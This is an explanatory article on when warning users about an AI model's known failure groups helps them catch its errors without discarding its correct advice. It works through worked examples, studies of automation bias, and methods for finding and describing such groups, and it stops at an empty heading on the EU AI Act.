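# Overriding AI errors in known failure groups without discarding correct advice

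## The two mistakes in using a model's advice, and when a warning can help

Many models are used for AI-assisted decision-making, in which the model proposes an answer (a diagnosis, a price estimate, a yes or no on an application) and a person decides whether to use it. The person stays responsible for the result and can, in principle, correct the model's errors, but doing so requires working out, case by case, when the model is wrong.

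Models seldom make errors evenly across all types of input. A developer who breaks test results down by input type will often find a *failure group*, which is a describable set of inputs on which the model is wrong clearly more often than on the rest. The model usually still gets some inputs in the group right. The developer can then give users a *warning*, which is any statement that the model is less reliable on that group, whether shown with a case or given in training beforehand. A warning is meant to change when people *override* the model, which means rejecting its answer and giving a different one.

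Suppose an accounts clerk checks expense claims with a model that reads each receipt and marks the claim "within policy" or "outside policy". The model is right on 95% of printed receipts and 60% of handwritten ones, and the employer knows this. If the employer says nothing, a clerk who always follows the model will get four in ten handwritten claims wrong. If the employer says "be careful with handwriting", the clerk will overrule the model on some of those claims, including some it got right, so the warning helps only if it removes more errors than it creates.

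### Four outcomes

Every case ends in one of four ways:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model correct** | Correct answer kept | Correct answer lost (under-reliance) |
| **Model wrong** | Error gets through (over-reliance) | Error caught, and repaired if the user finds the right answer |

The *catch rate* is the share of the model's wrong answers that the user rejects. The *loss rate* is the share of its correct answers that the user rejects. A user who rejects a wrong answer may still not find the right one. For example, a clerk who sees that the model misread an amount still has to read the amount. The *fix rate* is the share of rejected wrong answers that the user replaces with the right one. When there are only two possible answers, the fix rate is 1, because rejecting one means giving the other.

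*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong answers from the model, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the terms the same way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure these mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only cases where the user first answered correctly alone and then switched to the model's wrong answer.

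The two definitions can give very different numbers. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, published counts for 109 dermatologists who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from a model that explained its answers. The model was wrong in 296 of 1,508 readings. The dermatologist's final answer was also wrong in 195 of those 296, so over-reliance is 66% by the wide definition. But in 131 of the 195, the dermatologist had already made the same mistake alone. The narrow definition counts only the 146 readings where the model was wrong and the dermatologist had been right alone. Dermatologists switched to the wrong answer in 64 of these, which gives 44%. The narrow definition is better for measuring the effect of the advice itself, while the wide one suits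 the question of whether a warning improved the results, because a wrong final answer is just as bad for the patient when the doctor had already made the same mistake alone.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the model's accuracy on some set of cases. A final answer is right if the model was correct and the user kept its answer, or if the model was wrong and the user both caught and fixed the error. So:

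team accuracy = *a* × (1 − loss rate) + (1 − *a*) × catch rate × fix rate

The dermatologists' results can be used to check the formula. The model was right in 80.4% of readings. The dermatologists rejected 218 of its 1,212 correct answers (a loss rate of 18.0%) and caught 101 of its 296 errors (a catch rate of 34.1%). The formula gives 0.659 + 0.067, or 72.6%, which matches the 1,095 correct final diagnoses. The advice helped, since the dermatologists had scored 66.2% alone, but they would have scored 80.4% by accepting every answer.

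Now compare accuracy before and after a warning. The model's own accuracy has not moved, so the change in team accuracy is (1 − *a*) times the rise in (catch rate × fix rate), minus *a* times the rise in the loss rate. A warning helps only if

(1 − *a*) × rise in (catch rate × fix rate) > *a* × rise in loss rate

The ratio *a* / (1 − *a*) is the number of percentage points by which the share of errors users fix must rise to offset a one-point rise in the loss rate. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the ratio is 3. A warning that leads users to fix 20 percentage points more of the errors then gains 5 points of accuracy, but a 6.7-point rise in the loss rate cancels the gain. For the same improvement in fixing errors, the rise that cancels the gain is 13.3 points at 60% accuracy and about 1 point at 95%. General scepticism therefore does much more harm where the model is nearly always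 right than where it is often wrong, which is the basic reason for aiming warnings at failure groups instead.

Ignoring the model on handwriting can therefore be a bad rule even when handwriting is the model's worst input. If a clerk rejects every answer in a group where each claim has two possible answers, the loss rate and the catch rate both become 1 and accuracy becomes 1 − *a*. For the handwritten claims, accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. Rejecting a random half of the answers gives 50%, which is still worse than rejecting none. As long as the model is right more than half the time in the group, the user needs some way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Deciding each claim from scratch is one way, provided the clerk reads handwriting better than the model does.

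A warning also needs over-reliance to work on, and some users have the opposite problem. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from colonoscopy to spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer disagreed with the model's and the model was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the model was the one in error, they held on to their own answer 80% of the time. On these figures, refusing correct advice spoiled about 14% of all cases, and giving up a right answer for a wrong one spoiled under 3%. A general warning would push such people further in the direction in which they already err. (In at least some of the datasets participants committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which probably made them harder to move.)

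So far both mistakes have counted equally, but often they should not. Let *k* be the harm from letting an error through divided by the harm from discarding a correct answer. In a two-answer task, the left side of the condition is then multiplied by *k*, and the exchange rate becomes *a* / ((1 − *a*) × *k*). Suppose paying an invalid claim costs the employer five times as much as refusing a valid one, and the model is 60% accurate on handwriting whichever answer it gives. When the model marks a claim "within policy", an error would mean paying an invalid claim, so *k* is 5 and the exchange rate drops from 1.5 to 0.3. The clerk should then override on fairly weak evidence. When the model marks a claim "outside policy", an error would mean refusing a valid claim, so *k* is one fifth and the exchange rate rises to 7.5. The same warning about handwriting should therefore make the clerk readier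 to overrule approvals but barely change how the clerk treats refusals. If the warning gives only the group's error rate, the user has to work out this difference alone.

### A thousand claims

For example, the clerk might review 1,000 claims, of which 100 have handwritten receipts and 900 have printed ones. The model gets 60 of the handwritten claims right and 40 wrong, and 855 of the printed claims right and 45 wrong. A clerk who accepts all of the model's advice makes 915 correct decisions.

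After a warning about handwriting, the clerk catches 28 of the 40 errors in the group and loses 12 of the 60 correct answers. That is a catch rate of 70%, a loss rate of 20%, and a net gain of 16.

But the warning may also make the clerk trust the model less in general. *Spillover* is a change, in either direction, in how users treat the model's answers outside the failure group. If the clerk now also overrules the model on 24 printed receipts, catching 4 of its 45 errors there but losing 20 of its 855 correct answers, the gain from the warning is gone.

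| Correct decisions | Accepts everything | Warning, no spillover | Warning with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (100 claims) | 60 | 76 | 76 |
| Printed (900 claims) | 855 | 855 | 839 |
| All 1,000 | 915 | 931 | 915 |

On printed receipts, the clerk discards 2.3% of the good answers and catches 9% of the errors. The exchange rate there is 19 to 1, so the clerk would have to catch about 44% of the errors to make up for the good answers lost. The clerk's overrides therefore lower accuracy on printed receipts, even though the clerk rejects errors at a higher rate than good answers. An employer who measured only the handwritten claims would miss this loss, see accuracy rise from 60% to 76%, and call the warning a success. How common such spillover is in real experiments and how developers find groups worth warning about are separate, empirical questions.

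### Better discrimination, or more willingness to accept

How often people accept a model's answers is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two thirds of the time. Users who accept two thirds of its answers could be right in every case, if they reject only errors, or in just a third of cases, if they reject only correct answers.

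Total accuracy is a better measure, but it still mixes two different changes. Users may get better at telling the model's correct answers from its wrong ones (*discrimination*), or they may become more or less willing to accept any answer it gives. If the model is usually right, more willingness alone will raise accuracy.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment that shows this happening. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether the asking price in a German listing was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers beforehand. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1 based on the photographs and technical specifications, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. The four interfaces ranged from one that showed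 only the advice to one that added separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, with a written explanation for every verdict.

Between the plainest and the richest interface, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. With two possible answers the accuracy formula reduces to 0.75 times the first rate plus 0.25 times the second:

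- plainest: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%
- richest: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%

Accuracy rose by 5.1 points even though people caught fewer of the model's errors. A catch rate 20 points higher with no change in the loss rate could have produced the same gain, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases. Neither group did well. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%, and across the whole experiment participants overrode correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

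Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer tells signals from noise, separates the two changes. Call acceptance of a correct answer a hit, with rate *H* (1 minus the loss rate), and acceptance of a wrong answer a false alarm, with rate *F* (1 minus the catch rate). The function *z* turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

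Sensitivity is 0 for someone who accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. The criterion measures general willingness to accept advice, with negative values showing a lean towards accepting and positive values a lean towards rejecting. From the pooled rates in the car experiment, sensitivity is about 0.31 with the plainest interface and 0.38 with the richest, both very low. The criterion changes much more, from about −0.31 to −0.56, which suggests that the richest interface mainly made users more willing to accept advice, whether correct or wrong. Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a different calculation. For each point by which acceptance of correct advice rose, rejection of wrong advice fell by 0.88 points, close to the one-point fall expected if people simply agreed more often.

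In the same data, on listings where the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed, showing that agreement raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. By the formulas above, accuracy rose 3.8 points while sensitivity fell from about 0.23 to 0.17. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, but it carried no information. The researchers had fixed the model's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. Showing participants that the verdicts disagreed could have served as a warning, but it changed nothing. This is weak evidence against warnings, because nobody told participants what disagreement meant and in this experiment it did not predict errors.

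Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern on a different task. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with recommendations from a 70% accurate model and some without. Recommendations lowered participants' criterion, the amount of evidence they wanted before answering yes, but made no significant difference to sensitivity or overall accuracy. The criterion here concerns the task itself and not the advice, because a hit means spotting a theme that is present. Participants with more relevant knowledge discriminated better, but their criterion did not depend on their knowledge.

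A warning rarely gives the user new evidence about the case at hand, but it can tell the user where to set the criterion, meaning how strong the evidence against the model's answer must be before overruling it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the standard theory, in which the best criterion is determined by how good or bad each outcome is, and a person with a decision aid should use different criteria depending on the aid's output. The same reasoning extends to groups, so a good warning leads the clerk to use separate criteria for printed and handwritten receipts instead of one for both. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the clerk should overrule the model when the evidence against its answer is stronger than the odds that it is correct, which are 19 to 1 for printed receipts and 1.5 to 1 for handwritten ones.

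How much that helps depends on the clerk's sensitivity. Catching 28 of 40 errors while rejecting 12 of 60 correct answers implies a *d′* of about 1.37 on handwritten claims, far higher than any in the car experiment. A clerk with a *d′* of 0.35, like those car buyers, would gain about one claim in a hundred from a perfectly placed criterion (under the theory's usual assumption of normal curves with equal spread). If the warning went too far and this clerk rejected about half of the answers on handwriting, the clerk would instead lose about three. So a warning to people who cannot judge the cases themselves can help very little and may do harm.

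### Skill on the cases the model gets wrong

Warnings suit skilled users, roughly speaking, but skill should be measured on the cases the model gets wrong rather than on average. When the model's answer is correct, a user can do no better than accept it. Any improvement over accepting every answer therefore has to come from the cases the model gets wrong, and a user who is good on average can be poor on those.

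*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of why. It treats the evidence about a case as a collection of cues. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each combines their cues into a single score for or against an answer. If the overlap is large, the two scores tend to be wrong together, because both include the same misleading cues.

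We can put numbers into their equations for a person and an AI that are each right 75% of the time overall. With no overlap, the person is right on 75% of the cases that the AI gets wrong. That falls to about 52% with an overlap of one half, and to about 32% with an overlap of 80%. If the model misreads a smudged digit, the clerk probably will too, so a warning about smudged digits won't help much. But a clerk who can ring the claimant has evidence that the model lacks.

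Overlap does further damage if the person treats the AI's answer as a fresh opinion and so counts the shared cues twice, a mistake that Kong and colleagues call correlation neglect. They prove that when such a person gives the AI full weight and more than half of its cues are shared, a weak AI can leave the person less accurate than having no AI. At 90% overlap, someone who is right 75% of the time alone does worse with any AI that is less than about 73% accurate. A person who distrusts the AI enough to give it only half weight is harmed by a smaller range of AIs. This suggests that a warning could help even without improving anyone's judgement, by reducing the weight users give to evidence they have already counted.

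Their own data give only limited support to the double-counting part. They fitted the model to ChatBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that crowdworkers answered alone and then with GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both now old. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI help. The estimated overlap was small (about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and near zero in moral reasoning), and the data ruled out the possibility that people ignored it completely. Distrust was the larger problem, with people giving the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

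The claim that people tend to be weak where the model is weak has firmer evidence, from people who answered without seeing the model's answer. The dermatologists' first diagnoses were right in 70% of the readings that the model got right and in 49% of those it got wrong. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a second person, working without AI advice, breaks the tie whenever the first person and the model disagree. The second person sided with the model 71% of the time when the model was right, but against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If anything, the 47% overstates people's skill on the model's errors, because it covers only the errors where the first person had found the right answer.

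Someone planning a warning needs to know how often the intended users, working without the model, are right on the cases in the failure group that the model gets wrong. A modest test can measure this. If the warning adds no new evidence about the case, the result is a rough upper limit on the share of these errors that the warning can help users catch. Users' overall test scores and years of experience are poor substitutes.

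### Experienced readers and wrong advice

Users may also fall short of that ceiling, because seeing a wrong answer makes it harder to find the right one. The best-known demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

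| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was correct, the three groups performed almost the same, with loss rates all near 20%. More experienced readers did noticeably better only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced then got fewer than half right. Because BI-RADS has several categories, a reader could reject a wrong category and pick another wrong one. The right-hand column counts that as a failure, so it is the catch rate multiplied by the fix rate, and readers may have noticed more of the errors than the column shows.

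The size of the drop should be treated with some caution. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, that the readings had no consequences, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The very experienced group had five people, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with unaided reading. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether some of the 12 mammograms the AI got wrong were hard for everyone.

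The dermatology counts do include an unaided comparison, and the result for skilled people is in the same direction. The 15 best performers made 26 wrong diagnoses alone and 38 with the model's support, out of 205. The model's support may not account for all of that rise, because Wies and colleagues chose the best performers by their unaided scores, and people chosen for high scores tend to do worse the next time.

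A smaller study that Sánchez describes avoids this problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, and Sánchez treats the result as only a signal. Still, these readers missed cancers with the AI that they were able to find without it. If a warning restored their unaided performance on such a group, the catch rate would rise by 32 points. If the AI were right on 75% of the group's cases, the warning would be worth giving as long as the loss rate rose by less than about 11 points.

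## Finding failure groups and choosing which ones to disclose

Before warning users about handwriting, a developer has to notice that it is a problem. The simplest way is to sort test cases by an existing label, such as receipt type, and calculate the model's accuracy for each type. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, using a model that detects cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on chest X-rays. The model was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. Its accuracy was 91% for patients under 60 and 84% for older patients. Among the labels they checked, accuracy was lowest for patients with oedema (excess fluid), at 80%. Groups like these are easy to warn about because a doctor can usually tell whether a patient belongs to one.

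A label only helps if someone recorded it. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% of devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% on age groups. Labels also follow distinctions that matter to people, and a model's errors may be concentrated in quite different groups.

Users can also find failure groups. A clerk who has seen the model misread three taxi receipts in a week may have found a group that was missing from the test data. But users don't report the receipts that the model read correctly, so their reports don't show how often it is wrong. The reports also leave out the errors that users didn't notice, which are the ones a warning is meant to help them catch. A report is therefore a good reason to measure the model's error rate on a few hundred taxi receipts with known answers, but it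 isn't enough to justify a warning yet.

*Slice discovery* automatically searches evaluation data for groups on which a model errs unusually often, without needing labels for the groups. Most methods start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each case so that similar cases get similar numbers. They then look for clusters of similar cases with many errors. Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of one such method, DOMINO, which clusters cases by both their embeddings and the model's predictions. It sorted their X-rays into 15 groups, with accuracy from 61% to 92%. Accuracy varied less across 17 groups based on recorded labels, from 80% to 94%.

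### How IntegrAI finds and describes a group

DOMINO looks for groups where a model errs. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed an algorithm called IntegrAI to produce rules for when a person should use a model's answer and when to ignore it. In their main task, a person judges whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contains a traffic light, with advice from an image-recognition model.

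The algorithm requires data on how people behave before they receive any rules. The researchers had 25 people do the task alone and then with the model. Along with the correct answers and the model's answers, they then had data on how people decide unaided and when they rely on the model. They counted a person as relying on the model only when the person pressed a button marked "Use AI Answer". Someone who read the model's answer and entered the same answer by hand counted as ignoring it, so the data probably understate reliance.

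The algorithm then works as follows.

1. It converts every photograph into an embedding, using a network called CLIP that places images and text in the same space. A photograph of a night-time highway therefore lies close to the words "highway at night".
2. For each photograph it scores two possible rules, "use the model's answer" and "ignore it". The score is the loss under the person's present habit minus the loss under the rule, where a wrong answer is a loss of 1. "Ignore it" scores +1 where the person now follows the model into an error that they would have avoided alone, −1 where the model now saves them from an error, and 0 where the rule makes no difference.
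3. It searches for a region of the space, and a rule to go with it, with the highest total score. A region has a centre, a radius and a weight for each dimension, so it is roughly a stretched sphere. The model's answer is one of the dimensions, which means that a region can be limited to photographs where the model reports a traffic light. There are limits on a region's size, and a minimum share of its cases must call for the same rule. In one test each region had to hold between 1% and 10% of the cases, and at least half of them had to agree.
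4. It assumes that people will now follow the new rule inside that region, recalculates the scores and searches for the next region.
5. It gives a language model (GPT-3.5 in the original work) captions of 15 random cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and asks for a description that separates them.
6. It looks for counterexamples to that description, namely the case outside the region that fits it best and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the lists and asks for a new description, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds.

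Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a region of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars, because captions tend to mention only what is present. The search then found a counterexample outside the region, a busy city street at night. After two rounds, the description specified an uncongested highway.

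The counterexamples helped less in testing than this example suggests. The researchers built each region around a single kind of object, such as photographs containing an apple, and measured how close each description came to the object's name. IntegrAI scored 68 out of 100 after ten rounds of refinement and 67 with no refinement, each with a margin of about 3. An older method, SEAL, scored 44, so most of IntegrAI's improvement over it came from other parts of the procedure.

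Finding the regions is harder than describing them. In a test with simulated people and a simulated model, the researchers knew the true regions and compared them with the regions each method found. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match. IntegrAI scored 0.41 on multiple-choice questions but only 0.06 and 0.08 on two sets of photographs, barely above chance. It scored higher than DOMINO on all three.

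### Why a difference between person and model matters

IntegrAI's scoring rule leaves out many groups where the model does badly. Suppose that the clerk's employer is considering the rule "decide these yourself" for three kinds of claim, with 100 claims of each:

| | Model's errors | Clerk's errors when working alone | Clerk's present habit | Errors removed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded receipts | 40 | 45 | Accepts the model's answer | −5 |
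| Hotel bills | 20 | 5 | Accepts the model's answer | 15 |
| Receipts for gifts | 40 | 10 | Decides alone | 0 |

The rule helps only on hotel bills, which a search for the model's worst inputs would rank last. On faded receipts the clerk is slightly worse than the model, and on gifts the clerk already ignores the model's advice. A list of the model's errors isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because they differ in how accurate the clerk is and whether the clerk already ignores the model.

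The experimental support for this is modest. Mozannar and colleagues calculated how many errors a person would make by following each method's rules exactly. IntegrAI's rules gave an error rate of 17.8% on the traffic-light photographs, against 18.9% for DOMINO's, and 45.3% against 48.1% on multiple-choice questions. The methods performed equally well on two other datasets. K-means, a standard clustering method that ignores errors when forming groups, also reached 45.3% on the questions. However, the researchers chose the best rule for every group under every method, so the comparison tests only how each method drew the group boundaries, not the more basic point that a rule should depend on what the person would do otherwise.

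Gathering data on people costs money, and a developer may have only the model's results. In that case, it makes sense to find groups from the model's errors and then test whether a small sample of intended users does better than the model on those cases.

### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures for deciding whether a group is worth teaching to users:

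coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all of the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Take the 1,000 expense claims from earlier, on which the model makes 85 errors, and suppose that the 900 printed receipts include 40 smudged ones and 10 in foreign currency:

| | Claims | Wrong | Correct | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
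| Handwritten | 100 | 40 | 60 | 47% | 0.67 |
| Printed, smudged | 40 | 20 | 20 | 24% | 1.00 |
| Printed, foreign currency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9% | 4.00 |
| Printed, all others | 850 | 17 | 833 | 20% | 0.02 |

Neither coverage nor error ratio is enough alone. Ordinary printed receipts have twice the coverage of foreign currency, but a warning about them would put 833 correct answers at risk to catch 17 errors. Foreign currency has by far the highest error ratio, but even a perfect warning about it would leave 91% of the errors unaddressed.

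An error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two correct ones, so the model is wrong one time in three. The ratio is the reciprocal of the break-even exchange rate from the previous section, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an exchange rate of 2. Once the ratio goes above 1 in a two-answer task, a user who reverses every answer does better than one who accepts them all. If a model fails this badly on a recognisable group, fixing it is probably more important than warning its users.

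Stringham and colleagues applied their cutoff of 0.5 to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems grouped by 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five standards passed the cutoff and together covered 37.6% of the model's errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one standard passed, covering 11.2% of errors. Even a perfect warning limited to that standard could address only about one in nine of GPT-4o's errors.

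This suggests, but doesn't prove, that as models improve, fewer groups stand out and each warning can prevent fewer errors. Both models are now old, and the comparison uses one dataset. With about 100 problems per standard, a measured error rate of one third is compatible with a true rate from 25% to 43%, so a standard near the cutoff could easily fall on either side. The counts also exclude one standard with 0% accuracy, which the researchers removed as an outlier, although such a group would be the easiest to warn about. The 89% of GPT-4o's errors outside the groups that met the cutoff may also have formed groups that the curriculum labels don't pick out. The researchers note that a lower cutoff may suit very accurate models or high-stakes work such as diagnosis.

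The type of task matters too. On mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, all five subject labels passed the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo, so they covered 100% of the errors. A user would learn only to be careful with mathematics in general. On the health questions, two subjects passed and covered 36.7% of the errors. The chest X-ray model from 2026, a specialised classifier and not a language model, had an average accuracy of 87%, but one of its 15 discovered groups still passed the same cutoff, with 61% accuracy and an error ratio of about 0.64.

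### Can automatic methods recover a known group?

Stringham and colleagues used the curriculum standards to test automatic discovery of failure groups. They already knew which standards passed the cutoff, so they hid the labels and checked whether four methods could describe the same groups from the problems alone. In the simplest method, direct prompting, they gave GPT-4o all the model's errors and asked what the errors had in common. In D5, they also showed GPT-4o the problems that the model got right. IntegrAI and a method based on mapper graphs formed clusters from embeddings, and GPT-4o then described the clusters.

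A second language model, o3-mini, then compared each description with each known group and rated the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). Each known group received the rating of its best match, and a method's score was the average across groups. For the direct method, a human judge also rated the descriptions, and the two sets of scores differed by 0.05 points on average. After reading some of the descriptions, the researchers judged that those rated 4 were usually detailed enough to teach from, while those rated 3 often left out something essential and could mislead.

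On school mathematics, direct prompting in its basic form scored between 2.86 and 3.92, depending on which model's errors it described, and it reached 4.47 on the MMLU mathematics subjects. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25. One of its descriptions, rated 3 for abstract algebra, referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would hardly help someone decide whether to trust an answer. Direct prompting also made mistakes, such as stressing the addition and subtraction of fractions when the known group was multiplying and dividing them. Having only one group to find didn't make the job easier, since direct prompting scored 3.00 on the single GPT-4o group, or 3.67 when it also had GPT-4o's written reasoning.

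IntegrAI was at a disadvantage because the researchers ran it without any data on people. The test therefore covers its search for model errors but not the comparison between person and model that it was built for. A larger limitation, which applies to all four methods, is that the scoring counts only the best match for each known group. A method loses no points for other descriptions that are wrong, and gains none for finding a real group that the curriculum labels miss.

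That makes it important to check a language model's description. Someone who hasn't seen the cluster can use the description alone to pick out the fresh cases that match, and the developer can then recalculate coverage and error ratio for those cases. These figures matter more than the ones for the original cluster, because users will have only the description.

### False groups

Anyone who checks enough groups will find some that look bad by luck. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of input, so it has no failure groups. If a developer checks 200 labels with ten test cases each, two or three labels will probably contain at least four errors and pass a cutoff of 0.5. With 50 cases per label, practically none will.

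Slice discovery makes the problem worse, because the algorithm can move a group's boundaries to take in as many errors as possible. The group's error rate will then nearly always be higher on the data used for the search than on new data. The remedy is to search for groups in one set of cases and measure their error rates on another.

Small samples also make it hard to estimate how large a real problem is. If the model gets 12 of 30 handwritten claims wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 25% to 58%. That corresponds to an error ratio (wrong answers to right ones) between 0.33 and 1.36, so the developer can't tell whether the model is right more than half the time. With 120 errors in 300 claims, the interval narrows to between 35% and 46%, which is precise enough to base a warning on.

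The study by Bissoto and colleagues is a good example of careful current practice. They trained the X-ray model on 178,684 images, fitted the discovery method on a separate 22,263 and measured the groups on another 22,281. They compared each group with all the remaining images, gave confidence intervals and applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. After this correction, accuracy still differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups. They also tested the method by adding two artificial marks, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, to copies of the X-rays in a way that misled a newly trained model. The method separated all four combinations of marks without any information about them, although the researchers acknowledge that they designed the marks to have a strong effect.

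They also removed the correct diagnosis from the information DOMINO normally uses for clustering. This lets software assign a new image to a group before anyone knows the diagnosis, which is necessary for a warning based on the group.

A difference can pass all these checks and still be useless to the person reading the X-ray. In the worst group, with 61% accuracy, the model reported an enlarged heart almost every time and was wrong in about 39% of those reports. Across the whole test set, its positive reports are wrong about 42% of the time, a figure calculated from the overall results (the model detects 47% of enlarged hearts and clears 94% of normal ones). So the worst group consists largely of positive reports that are no less reliable than the model's positive reports in general. Because the clustering used the model's predictions, it was likely to produce groups like this, and part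 of the wide spread in accuracy across the discovered groups comes from the method itself.

Bissoto and colleagues recommend flagging another group, associated with heavier men, for manual review because the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. (The interval runs from about 0 to 20%, which implies only a few dozen men with the condition.) That detection rate is clearly worse than average for patients who have an enlarged heart. But the condition was uncommon in the group, and by the same arithmetic about 7% of the model's negative reports there were wrong, against about 9% overall. A doctor who rechecked negative reports on heavier men would therefore find no more missed cases per report than one who rechecked negative reports at random. In a group associated with women and with support devices such as tubes, about 14% of negative reports were wrong, so a warning about that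 group would direct doctors to reports that are more likely than average to be wrong.

These percentages are approximate because they come from rounded figures, but they suggest a precaution. Before disclosing a group, a developer should calculate the model's error rate within it separately for each answer the model can give, and compare each rate with the rate for the same answer outside the group. The rates should be separated this way because users know the model's answer, but not the true one, when they make their decision.

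### Missed groups

No method can find a group that the evaluation data don't contain. If the employer tested its model only on receipts from head office, it won't learn how well the model handles receipts from a newly opened branch abroad. User reports are most valuable here, because they come from cases where the model is actually used.

A search can also miss failure groups that are in the data, so a developer who runs one search with one embedding has only a partial list. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their search with BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text, instead of the general-purpose CLIP. The accuracy gaps were about as large, but the groups were different. Four of the 15 new groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before, and a link with body mass index disappeared.

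Some groups are visible in the performance figures but hard to describe. Two of the X-ray groups had similar profiles on every recorded attribute, yet the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a specialist look through the images for a shared feature that nobody had recorded. Until someone finds one, users can't be told how to recognise these cases, though software could still mark them or send them to a specialist.

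### Choosing what to disclose

A search may produce a dozen candidates, and users will remember only a few. Stringham and colleagues argue that disclosing five groups burdens users more than disclosing one, which seems right, although they didn't test different numbers of groups. It is probably better to start with the one or two groups where a warning could prevent the most errors, and add others only if they are worth the extra effort.

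Users must also be able to recognise the group when a case comes up, which they can do with a description like "handwritten" but not with "requires complex reasoning". In Stringham and colleagues' user study, people sometimes applied a description to questions that it didn't fit. A developer can check for this with little effort by asking a few intended users to sort some mixed cases using the description.

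The last consideration is whether users can correct the errors. Suppose that clerks tested without the model get the right answer on 30 of the 40 handwritten claims that the model gets wrong, 4 of the 20 smudged ones and all 8 in foreign currency. Handwriting should come first because a warning about it could prevent the most errors. Smudged receipts have more than twice the coverage of foreign currency, but a warning about them could prevent at most half as many errors. Foreign currency is a reasonable second choice because the clerk can lose only two correct answers there, and it could come first if those claims were for much larger sums. For smudged receipts, asking employees for a cleaner copy would help more than a warning.

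Sometimes a developer can repair the model instead. One of the X-ray groups on which the model did worst contained many patients with pacemakers, and Bissoto and colleagues retrained it to do better on that group. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers, but the test included only 200 such images, so the gain could be due to chance.

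### What the EU AI Act requires

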